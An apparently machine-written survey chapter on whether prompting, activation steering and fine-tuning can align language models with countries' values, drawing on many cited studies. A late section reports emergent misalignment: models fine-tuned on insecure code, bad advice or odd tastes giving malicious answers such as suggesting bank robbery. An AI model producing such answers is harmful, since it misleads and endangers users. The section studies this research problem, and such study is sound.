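If a model can already write as an Indonesian columnist, a prompt may be enough to make it answer like one. Activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs, might do the same. Both methods leave the weights unchanged, so a model that gives Indonesian answers under either must already have been able to produce them. A fine-tuned model that gives the same answers by default may have learned only when to use them. If both methods fail, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or researchers may have chosen the wrong words or vector.

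When prompting or steering succeeds, the result needs checking too, because a prompt that states a population's opinions gives the model the answers. Steering vectors can also add information. A vector computed from two sets of ordinary prompts adds little, but training one on many approved answers is close to fine-tuning.

### Playing a citizen and predicting one

The simplest method is cultural prompting. Tao and colleagues had placed OpenAI's models on the cultural map by asking them to answer a survey as an average human being. They then repeated the survey, asking the models to answer as an average human being born and living in a particular country. With GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, this brought the answers closer to the real population's position for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories. The result is based on ten survey questions and on models that are now several generations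 old.

Wedgwood and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026, with 101 questions, four newer models and 13 pairings of a country with a language. Each of the three framings that name a country is one short sentence, such as "I am from Egypt". The table shows how much closer each prompt moved a model's answers to the country's, compared with asking the plain question in English. Distances run from 0 to 1.

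| Model | Starting distance | User is from the country | Answer as a citizen | Predict a citizen's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The best result closed only about a fifth of the distance. The measure understates the improvement, because the models gave one answer per question and no single answer can match a divided population. In the earlier example of a population split between 3 and 7, a model that moved from 7 to 5 would not score any better, because both answers are 2 points away on average. But the models also made many unhelpful changes. GPT-5.4's predictions differed from its plain English answers by 0.261 on average but were only 0.073 closer to the target.

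Asking for a prediction worked better than asking for role play in all 13 pairings for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude. Most of these models seem to contain more information about a country's opinions than they use when playing one of its citizens, so weak role play is poor evidence that a model lacks that information. One possible reason for the gap is that the assistant's own leanings affect the characters it plays, as the work on persona selection suggested. The wording may also have contributed, because every prompt ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to its own view if it was unsure.

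Jordan gained most from prediction with three of the four models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also did well. Britain, Canada and the United States did badly with every model. GPT-5.4 gained 0.010 to 0.025 on these three, and Qwen's predictions were further from all three populations than its plain answers. The models had less to gain because their usual answers already suit these countries better. Qwen's losses suggest that the models also struggle with small differences between similar countries.

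Much of the success was on questions about religiosity, where GPT-5.4's predictions were 0.384 closer to people's answers. It greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. It also predicted that Argentinians and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic. One would expect these errors from a model that relies mostly on a country's reputation. None of the three small models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi predicted its home population's answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

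### Longer prompts and the wrong country

Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, gave models real survey answers as examples. They used 237 statements that Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein made from World Values Survey questions. Each statement has a blank and two words that could fill it, such as "important" or "unimportant" in a statement about religion's importance to the speaker. Before each statement they placed five others, completed with the majority answer in a given country. They tested Llama 3 8B in English with American answers, and found 117 statements on which it did not always agree with the majority. The examples improved its answers on 73 percent of these, and where they helped, they usually removed most of the error.

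Five answers contain little information, so the model must have filled in the rest of the profile itself. Bigelow and colleagues' formula would predict this if each example raises the odds of an American persona. However, the method worked best when the examples were worded like the test statement. A model that has just read that Americans consider friends important can guess what they think of family without adopting a persona. The United States is also an easy case, because the models matched American answers fairly well from the start.

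Models were harder to move on moral dilemmas. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. They measured the strength of six preferences in each model, such as favouring the young over the old or the many over the few, and computed the distance between these and the preferences of people in each of 20 countries. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter open model, started at a distance of 0.454. Prompting it with a paragraph describing the country's values left the distance at 0.452, and steering with a vector reduced it to 0.430. They reduced it further, to 0.346, by posing each dilemma under four descriptions (three of age groups and one of the whole country), combining the answers, and pulling each decision towards the average of earlier ones for the same country.

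The improvement may have depended little on using the right country. The researchers repeated the test on two Qwen models, giving the method the profile of a random country or of the most dissimilar one. This made the smaller model's result worse by at most 0.003, compared with a total improvement of 0.07 to 0.09, depending on the baseline. For the larger model, the loss was about 0.02. Dao-Sy and colleagues note that their measure rewards less extreme choices, so much of the apparent movement towards a country may have been a shift to less extreme choices. A study that prompts a model as an Indonesian should therefore check whether a prompt for Brazil brings it just as close to Indonesians.

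### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green", the colour of most Japanese pumpkins, when asked about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap and measures it with two-option questions about names, cities and other cultural facts. One version of the question was in English and began with a statement such as "I live in Turkey", while the other was in Turkish and named no country.

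Most models scored more than 10 percentage points higher when the prompt named the country. The largest gap, 68 points, was for Aya, a small model designed to be multilingual, on questions in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, for example 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B compared with 37 for the 8B version. Starting the prompt with a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gap. So the knowledge was in the models, but the language of the question was too weak a cue to bring it out.

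These questions mostly have right answers, and a model can name a common Turkish first name without expressing different values. Values seem harder to shift this way, since Wedgwood and colleagues used almost the same words to tell models where the user came from and saw changes between −0.007 and 0.038. It also isn't obvious that the values a model expresses should depend on the user's country. A woman in Cairo who asks about divorce may not want a chatbot to guess her opinion from where she lives.

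### Adding a vector

Veselovsky and colleagues built a steering vector for each country much as other researchers built the persona vectors described earlier, from the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. One set stated the country and the other did not. While the model, Gemma 2 9B, writes, they add the vector v to its activations h at one layer, with a strength α:

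h ← h + αv.

A negative α pushes the model the other way, here towards American answers. The table gives the share of answers that suited the country when the question was in the local language. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

| Country | No country named | With the vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 77.7% | 88.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
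| Turkey | 56.0% | 70.1% | 91.3% |

The vector recovered part of the prompt's effect. A vector computed only from questions about names worked almost as well on the other tasks, so it captured more than a list of names. The researchers also averaged the vectors of all countries but one and applied the result to that country. In Turkish, this gave 67.8 percent, nearly as much as Turkey's own vector. Most of the effect there seems to come from a general push towards local answers, with the language determining which country counts as local.

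A model can hardly have a separate direction for each moral question, so the harder test is whether vectors can move values precisely. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) rewrote the ten questions of the cultural map as 600 everyday dilemmas. One asks whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They tried to steer three small models towards the values of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, and measured the probabilities of the two options in each dilemma, which avoids refusals. To check that the dilemmas measured the intended values, they gave both the original and rewritten versions to 65 Vietnamese people. The answers to the two versions were significantly related for six of the ten questions.

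Their vectors did move the models, up to a point. Beyond a strength of about 0.5 or 0.6, adding more of a vector had no further effect, which limits how far one direction can take a model. The vectors also moved the models along the wrong axis. Dang and colleagues measure this with the ratio

E = |unintended change| / |intended change|.

E was between 0.72 and 0.81 for the three models, so pushing a model one unit towards secular values also moved it about three quarters of a unit along the self-expression axis. The two axes are also correlated across real countries (0.47), so the models may have learned a real pattern. But several Latin American countries don't fit this pattern because they combine strong religious belief with high self-expression, and steering along a single direction can't easily move a model to that combination.

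Combining a steering vector with a prompt brought all three models closer to the target countries than either did alone. For the Llama model, the prompt alone had no significant effect, but the combination had a small, significant one. Testing only the prompt could therefore have wrongly suggested that the model could not be moved. However, the prompt in this combination described the country's typical survey answers, and the researchers chose the vector's strength by comparing the results with the country's real position. The experiment therefore shows that the models could use this information, but not that they already had it. In the same experiment, Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 60.8 to as low as 53.0 percent.

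A fixed direction can also help in one format and do damage in another. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on the everyday customs of countries that share a language. When the prompt named the country, an averaged vector raised multiple-choice accuracy in Portuguese from 26.2 to 42.8 percent, but lowered a judging model's score for open-ended answers from 5.79 to 2.64 out of 10. In Arabic, accuracy stayed at 21.7 percent and the open-ended score fell from 3.07 to 2.07.

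The model may have had suitable open-ended answers despite the low scores. Performance with averaged vectors sometimes collapsed when the researchers increased the strength slightly, so the vector may have damaged the writing. Bounhar and colleagues avoided the loss with vectors trained on pairs of better and worse answers, which scored 5.92 and 6.15 in Portuguese and 3.21 in Arabic. But this is preference optimisation applied to a vector, using answers that Google's Gemini wrote, so the scores are weak evidence of what Gemma knew beforehand.

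### Whose opinions does role play reproduce?

Naming a country in a prompt tends to produce a narrower picture of that country. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, with and without a stated country. The stories were more alike when the prompt named the country, and a judging model rated them as more stereotyped. Stories written with a steering vector stayed nearly as varied as those written without any cue. Naming a country also doesn't guarantee that the change is accurate. In the survey comparisons of *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, personas always changed the answers of the trained version of a model more than those of the base version, but the trained version's answers could match people's less well. Adjusting its confidence removed most of this loss, but the model still misjudged which groups agree with a statement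 more than others.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, compared models' role-played answers with those of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Role play brought the models closer to each community's answers to a questionnaire on basic values, but random subsets of the participants represented their community much better than the models did. When the prompts described individuals of different ages and backgrounds, the models' answers varied less than those of the real groups.

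The models also matched some people better than others. They were closer to adults under 45 than to older ones, and in Singapore they were closer to Chinese, Malay and Indian participants than to smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly every case, they were closer to what participants believed their community valued than to participants' own values. The country prompt asked for widely shared values, which may explain part of this, but adding personal details did not remove the unevenness. For a national team, this means a model could reproduce a country's public image of itself and still misrepresent what its people privately think.

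Yao and colleagues also tested whether improvements on questionnaires extend to concrete situations. They asked people and models questions such as what to tell a friend who wants to leave a stable job to pursue an artistic dream. Each respondent chose and ranked the values that mattered most, then wrote an answer. Role play brought the leading commercial models closer to people on a second questionnaire, about cultural dimensions, but did not consistently bring their value rankings in these situations closer to people's.

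Questionnaires may be part of the problem. The study used each participant's own questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A person's general profile is therefore a poor guide to how they will weigh a particular case, and a model that reproduced the profile perfectly could still give advice that few people in the country would give. Fine-tuning on survey answers may have the same weakness, because the training data may contain little information about how people weigh values in the situations in which users ask for help.

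### Why a prompt is not a default

Prompting and steering show that models have a fair amount of usable knowledge about what people in other countries believe. The evidence is strongest for religion and for facts such as names, and weaker for trust in institutions and moral dilemmas. This makes the selection account plausible for a country's best-known opinions, since fine-tuning could bring out answers the model can already give. The original model with a good prompt also provides a baseline for judging national models. If a fine-tuned model comes no closer to Indonesians' answers than this baseline, we need not suppose it learned new values. If it comes much closer on new questions, it may have learned something, or the prompt may have been poor.

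None of this changes the model's default values. Suppose a prompt raises the share of locally typical answers from 40 to 70 percent, but only one user in twenty includes it. Across all users, the share rises to only 41.5 percent. The users who would benefit most may not know that the model leans towards another country's values, so they have no reason to write the prompt. Wedgwood and colleagues' results suggest that just mentioning where they live would help them little.

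A company can put an instruction such as "answer as an Indonesian" into a hidden system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation. This changes the default behaviour of that company's product, but anyone else who downloads the weights gets the old default, and a user can write something that pulls the model away from the instruction. The instruction also makes the model play a role. It gives its idea of what an Indonesian would say to a survey, while a ministry that pays for a national model presumably wants an assistant that gives suitable advice in its own voice.

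## What does fine-tuning on values change?

Fine-tuning, unlike a system prompt, changes the default for everyone who uses the weights. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) gave the clearest evidence that fine-tuning sets this default in *Value Drifts*. They post-trained four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3, and tested each one repeatedly during the process to see when the opinions in its answers changed.

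### How to measure a drift

The test has 550 open questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration, religion and family. Bhatia and colleagues adapted them from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset. At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The model's value on a topic T is the average of these estimates,

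v(s, T) = average of p(s | question, answer),

where s is one of the three stances. When two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 92 percent of the time.

The drift magnitude is the change in a stance over one stage of training:

M(s, T) = v_end(s, T) − v_start(s, T).

The drift time is the share of the stage's training steps that pass before the stance comes within a 95 percent confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.1 means the stance had moved about as far as it would during the stage after a tenth of the steps.

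The researchers ran SFT on each base model with two popular datasets. WildChat contains conversations between real users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions. Yet after training on WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. After training on Alpaca, its neutral share rose by only 0.01 and its supportive share by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the data, as about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

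A Qwen model moved in the same directions as Llama on both datasets, so the SFT data seem to matter more for the default than the base model's country of origin. This would also help explain why Borah and colleagues found that the tuned models of two Chinese developers moved in opposite directions.

In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, however, 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced discussions. Much of the drift was probably a model learning to refuse, which Chen and colleagues had already found to be among the easiest things to teach. A ministry that wants its model to take a position on a disputed territory is unlikely to count learning to refuse as learning a value.

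Nine percent of the training is still about 69,000 conversations, because the team trained the model on some 256,000 conversations three times. They saved the model only once every 64,000 conversations, so the change could have finished much earlier.

A fast shift could result from either selection or rewriting. If the base model can already imitate evasive speakers, a few evasive examples could be enough to make one of them its default. But 69,000 examples are also plenty to teach a model to be evasive in any role. One could test this by asking the tuned model to answer as a committed opponent of immigration and checking whether it does so as firmly as it did before fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues did not try this, and they left the influence of pretraining to later work.

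### What preference optimisation adds

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) experiments with toy behaviours, such as expressing concern for animal welfare, and treats learning a behaviour and keeping it through later training as separate problems. Bhatia and colleagues examined the second problem by applying preference optimisation to their SFT models, using two standard datasets of about 61,000 pairs each. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point.

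Most of the shifts were small. On one dataset, the three methods raised support for abortion by 0.05 to 0.11. The researchers describe the drift as minimal, but that doesn't fit every case, since SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27. They attribute the small shifts to the data, because the better and worse responses in most pairs take much the same stance and differ in length, tone or style.

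To test this explanation, they had a large Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained the SFT models to prefer the supportive responses and, in a separate run, the opposing ones. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained from this training in the smaller Llama that had already undergone SFT on WildChat.

| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
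|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already leans towards and moves it only partway towards others. That holds for immigration but not for abortion. A model that had been neutral on abortion at least 85 percent of the time opposed it in at least 90 percent of its answers after DPO. Training on the same responses with the preference labels swapped made the model support abortion almost as firmly. Its neutral default was not deeply fixed, since one short round of training could push it to either extreme.

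The researchers attribute PPO's lack of effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a smaller penalty did allow larger drifts. Another reason may be that a model that nearly always declines to take sides gives PPO few opinions to reward, which fits Li and Liu's distinction between eliciting and creating a behaviour. Consistent with this, training on Alpaca made a model take sides more often, and PPO then moved that model 0.37 towards opposing immigration. (The paper prints identical magnitudes for its Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, so one set is probably a copying error.) A national team that starts from a cautious instruction-tuned model may therefore have to write the opinions it wants the model to hold.

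### From survey ratings to moral judgments

Bhatia and colleagues trained and tested their models on conversation, so their results can't show whether a change carries over from one format to another. Testing that requires care, because further training of almost any kind alters some survey answers. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 2,000 sentences from the Bible, the Quran, Wikipedia or the news, then had it complete statements based on the World Values Survey in 13 languages. Between 7 and 43 percent of its answers changed. The amount of text mattered more than its content or language. Among the news sources, articles from Reuters tended to change more answers than those from a left-leaning magazine or a right-leaning broadcaster. The model was far smaller than today's assistants, but the experiment shows that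 answers can shift after training on values for reasons other than the values themselves.

Nie and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing each tuned model with a control trained the same way on the model's original ratings. They wrote 594 statements expressing the ten Schwartz values, such as achievement, security and conformity, and combined them with differently worded questions to make 16,000 survey items. They first recorded each model's ratings of the statements on a scale from 1 to 6. To weaken one value, they changed its ratings to 1, kept the ratings for the other nine, and trained a LoRA adapter on the result.

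In the three models tested, average ratings of new statements expressing the weakened value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings for the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6. Nie and colleagues then used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. A person who cares a lot about security would probably say the refusal was fine, and someone who doesn't would be more likely to blame the writer. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdict that strong or weak commitment to it would imply. Two people who checked 290 of the posts found these labels mostly reasonable.

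The researchers measured the effect as

gain = Σ wᵢ · (pᵢ after value training − pᵢ in the control),

where pᵢ is the probability of a verdict. The weight w is 1 for the verdict expected from someone who cares little about the value, −1 for the opposite verdict and 0.5 for the one that remains. Suppose the control gives "in the wrong" 20 percent and "not in the wrong" 70 percent, and the tuned model gives them 30 and 60 percent. Ten points of probability have moved, but the gain is 20, because the formula counts both the rise and the fall. The table shows the average gains in percentage points for SFT on the ratings and for two alternatives based on the same statements.

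| Model | SFT on ratings | DPO | Steering, two variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 and −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | −3.6 | 0.7 and 1.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 and −0.4 |

So even Qwen's gain could come from moving about 9 points of probability from one verdict to its opposite. More than half of Qwen's gain came from a single value, security, where the gain was 60.7. Without security, Qwen's average gain would be about 9.5, close to Llama's.

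The poor result for DPO doesn't contradict Bhatia and colleagues, who used it to move stances a long way. Nie and colleagues trained their model to prefer short statements rejecting a value over short statements affirming it, whereas Bhatia and colleagues trained theirs on full answers to users' questions. The comparison shows that SFT on ratings worked better than DPO for Nie and colleagues' data, but not that DPO can't change values.

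#### The failure of conformity

Conformity did not transfer. Training lowered the models' ratings of new conformity statements by 1.9 to 3.1 points, but their verdicts on Reddit moved slightly in the wrong direction, by 2.4 to 3.6 points. Nie and colleagues suspected the wording. About three quarters of the conformity statements contained words such as "follow", "obey" or "respect", while statements of other values more often described someone choosing or pursuing something. When GPT-4o rewrote the conformity statements in more active terms, the gains became positive in all three models, at 2.0 to 3.6 points. Rewriting statements of other values in more passive terms had the opposite effect. For universalism, which includes concern for all people and for nature, Qwen's gain fell from 14.6 to −11.8 points.

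The phrasing of the statements mattered more than we would expect if training had simply reduced the weight a model gives to a value. The models seem to have learned something that depends on both the value and how people express it. This is awkward for a national team because obedience, respect for elders and religious duty are among the things countries differ on most, and people naturally describe them as rules to follow.

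Strengthening a value worked less well than weakening one. When Nie and colleagues changed the ratings to 6 instead of 1, the verdicts moved in the intended direction by 0.6 points for Falcon, 3.6 for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen. The models had already rated most values highly, which left little room for an increase.

Transfer to moral verdicts counts against a strict format-bound account, since the training items were ratings and the Reddit posts were stories. There was also some transfer to decisions in text-based adventure games that reward players for completing goals. Models with a weakened achievement value scored lower than the control in all three cases, though weakening power had no consistent effect. Still, the results for conformity were much as the format-bound account predicts. The models also chose from fixed options in both tests, so the results are little evidence of what advice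 they would write for an unhappy spouse.

Selection explains the survey results less well. For fine-tuning to reduce only the importance a model gives to security by selecting a persona, the model would already need a persona that cares little for security but otherwise shares its usual outlook. It would need similar personas for the other nine values. Pretraining may supply them, but a simpler explanation is that the model learned new answers. It could have done so by learning just a rule for rating statements about security, though the transfer to Reddit shows that for several values it learned more than that. It remains unclear whether the old attitude to security was still available, because no one asked the tuned models to play a cautious person.

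### Survey answers and richer text

If the wording of training data matters so much, descriptions of everyday life might teach a culture's values better than survey answers do. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu et al., 2025) tested this by training separate LoRA adapters for ten cultures on World Values Survey answers, Wikipedia articles, NormAd (a collection of everyday situations and social norms), or combinations of these. Each adapted model then classified texts from all ten cultures as offensive or not. The team scored the results with F1, which combines the share of offensive texts a model finds with the share of texts it labels offensive that really are.

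Training on survey answers alone raised the average F1 of the base Llama 3.1 8B from 23.8 to 27.2 but lowered the instruction-tuned version's from 30.0 to 28.0. The share of unusable responses fell from about 20 to 15 percent for the base model and from 21 to 11 percent for the instruction-tuned one. Adilazuarda and colleagues infer that the training mainly taught the models to follow instructions. If the adapters had learned their cultures' outlooks, each should have done best on its own culture's texts, but the Llama adapters showed no such pattern.

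They summarise this with a score for distinctiveness. If M(i, j) is the F1 of culture i's adapter on culture j's texts, and there are n cultures, the score is

D = (1/n) Σ M(i, i) / max_j M(j, i).

It equals 1 if every culture's own adapter is the best one for its texts. The table gives the results for three instruction-tuned models.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
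| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey answers and everyday situations | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Survey answers and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adding everyday situations clearly helped Llama, whose F1 also rose from 29.6 to 40.9. For Gemma and Qwen, F1 changed by less than a point. In those two models, adding Wikipedia slightly reduced distinctiveness, and the full mixture did worse than survey answers alone. These results contradict the paper's claim that richer text consistently improves distinctiveness.

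The score is also flawed because ten identical adapters would get a perfect 1, each tying for best on its own culture's texts. Qwen's 0.94 could therefore mean that its adapters had learned ten distinct outlooks or that they hardly differed. A low score does show a problem, because at 0.76 a culture's own adapter performed on average about a quarter worse than the best one available. This makes the experiment better evidence against relying on survey answers alone than for any particular replacement. Llama's results with survey data fit the format-bound account well, because the adapters learned to answer in the required form but showed little sign of a culture's own standards when judging offence.

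### The loss of disagreement

Ziaei measured how varied a model's answers are when it plays different people, whereas the earlier results all concern a model's average answer or its score on a task. Each prompt described a survey respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general outlook in about 60 words. Ziaei ran this test on successive stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented series of models that the American institute AI2 built from the Llama 3.1 70B base. The last row of the table shows Ziaei's own model, which started from the DPO stage of Tulu 3.

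| Stage | Answers matched | Dispersion ratio, all | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO stage, trained further on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) halved the spread of the model's answers and raised accuracy by less than a point. The gap between Western and other countries also appeared at this stage. Some of the base model's spread was surely noise, since it was wider than the spread of people's answers and the base model's average error was larger than the SFT model's. But the base model also had the smallest Wasserstein distance from people's answers of all 16 models and variants in the study, at 0.52, compared with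 0.71 after SFT.

For the last row, Ziaei used DPO on 100,000 answers to 15 questions from respondents in 12 countries. Each pair contained the respondent's own answer and a different one from someone else. On six new questions, the model matched 57.9 percent of answers, the best result in the study, and the distance to people's answers fell from 0.69 to 0.55. However, always choosing the most common answer to each question would have matched 52.6 percent, and choosing the most common answer in each country would have matched 63.2 percent. The second figure is slightly inflated because Ziaei calculated the most common answers from the same data used for scoring. Even so, the trained model scored only halfway between the two baselines, although it had a description of every respondent and the baselines had none.

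Training for accuracy reduces variety because a model is most accurate when it always gives the most common answer. Suppose 70 percent of the people who fit a description answer 1 and 30 percent answer 5. A model that always answers 1 matches 70 percent of them, while a model that answers 1 and 5 in the right proportions matches only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent. Ziaei tried to restore the spread of a Qwen model's answers by rewarding each answer according to how many people in the country had given it. The best strategy was still to choose the most common answer every time, and the model's dispersion ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

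The survey-trained Tulu model's ratio for Nigeria was 0.11, so it gave nearly all Nigerians the same answers. For Indonesia, its ratio was 0.28, and it matched 68.2 percent of answers, more than for any other country. A low ratio is not always a fault, because Ziaei estimated that even an ideal guesser who knew only the descriptions and gave a best estimate for each person would have an average ratio of about 0.31. The ideal guesser's ratio for Indonesia is 0.26, so the model's answers there varied about as much as good guesses would. For Nigeria, the ideal guesser's ratio is 0.31, nearly three times the model's, so the model's answers did not reflect differences that the descriptions should have revealed. Choosing answers more randomly made little difference. At the highest setting tested, only 3.7 percent of the answers changed, and the overall ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

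Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar loss with SFT. They trained six smaller models on the survey answers of 280 people from 14 countries and tested them on other respondents. Training brought the models' answers 1.7 to 11.9 points closer to people's on a 100-point scale, but it also made personas from different countries answer more alike. Before training, answers differed between countries by 17.5 to 31.2 points, compared with 37.9 for real people. After training, the difference was below 11 points in every model and only 0.5 in one Gemma model. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54 percent of real respondents said "somewhat", while nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" for every persona.

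This is the hardest result for the selection account to explain. On that account, a prompt describing a Nigerian trader or an Australian teacher should still produce that person's old answers. Instead, personas that used to disagree now mostly agree. In terms of the persona formula, either their answer rates have converged, which would be rewriting, or the descriptions no longer produce different personas. Stronger prompts could distinguish these possibilities, but both studies used fixed ones. Zhang and colleagues also report that, in most of the settings they tested, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons most active on the survey questions before training were still among the most active afterwards. That fits poorly with the idea that training mostly reuses existing personas, although they don't claim that the change in neurons caused the loss of variety.

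Both teams tested survey-trained models on more survey questions, so the format-bound account could still explain the further loss of variety from survey training, and these models may well give varied answers in conversation. But that account doesn't explain the larger loss in Tulu 3, where general instruction tuning halved the spread of survey answers before any survey training.

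## Does training on one narrow trait change the model's whole character?

Most of these experiments measured the values that training was meant to change. If fine-tuning selects a persona, other traits should change too, because the model becomes more likely to imitate speakers who also have opinions on topics absent from the training examples. A team that teaches a model one local habit would then also bring out the traits that accompany that habit in the pretraining text, including opinions nobody wanted.

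Nie and colleagues' results seem to count against the idea that training on one trait changes a model's whole character, since weakening one value hardly changed the ratings for the others. But the training data kept the old ratings for those other values, which probably stopped them from changing much. A fairer test would train a model on one trait without specifying the others.

### Insecure code and old bird names

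In the best-known test of this kind, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples for each. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Training on correct advice did not produce this effect.

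In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment with four models and trained a control version of each on secure code. GPT-4o scored the answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
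| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Even training on secure code lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so the fairest comparison is between the last two columns. In that comparison, training on insecure code lowered the models' scores by 21 to 52 points.

According to the persona account, people who slip security holes into code are more likely than others to be malicious, so training on such code adds weight to malicious characters. Wang and colleagues found support for this in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, to look for features that had become more active after training. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was also highly active on pretraining text that quoted morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model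 produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them.

The change was also easy to undo. After 35 training steps, each with four examples of secure code, only 0.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5 percent, although the advice has nothing to do with code. This is consistent with a change to the character the model plays by default, but a shallow change to the weights might be just as easy to reverse.

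*The persona selection model* describes a more harmless example, in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. Someone who uses those names probably lived in the nineteenth century, so the training may have made a speaker from that century more likely. But it could also have strengthened features that the model uses for any text of that period, which wouldn't require a character.

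Training a model on unusual tastes can have worse effects. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular preferences in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions, even though none of the training answers was harmful, while a control trained on popular tastes did not. This is the most worrying of these results for a team fine-tuning a foreign model for its own country, because local tastes in food or music may look eccentric by the standards of the mostly English text the model was trained on. But the preferences in the experiment were deliberately odd, whereas millions of people share a national cuisine and write about it.

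*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an explanation without personas, arguing that narrow training erodes a model's earlier alignment training. Wang and colleagues' results make this unlikely to be the full explanation. They also gave bad-advice training to a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The version without refusal training had still learned to be helpful, though, and the bad advice could have eroded that.

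### Traits from characters in stories

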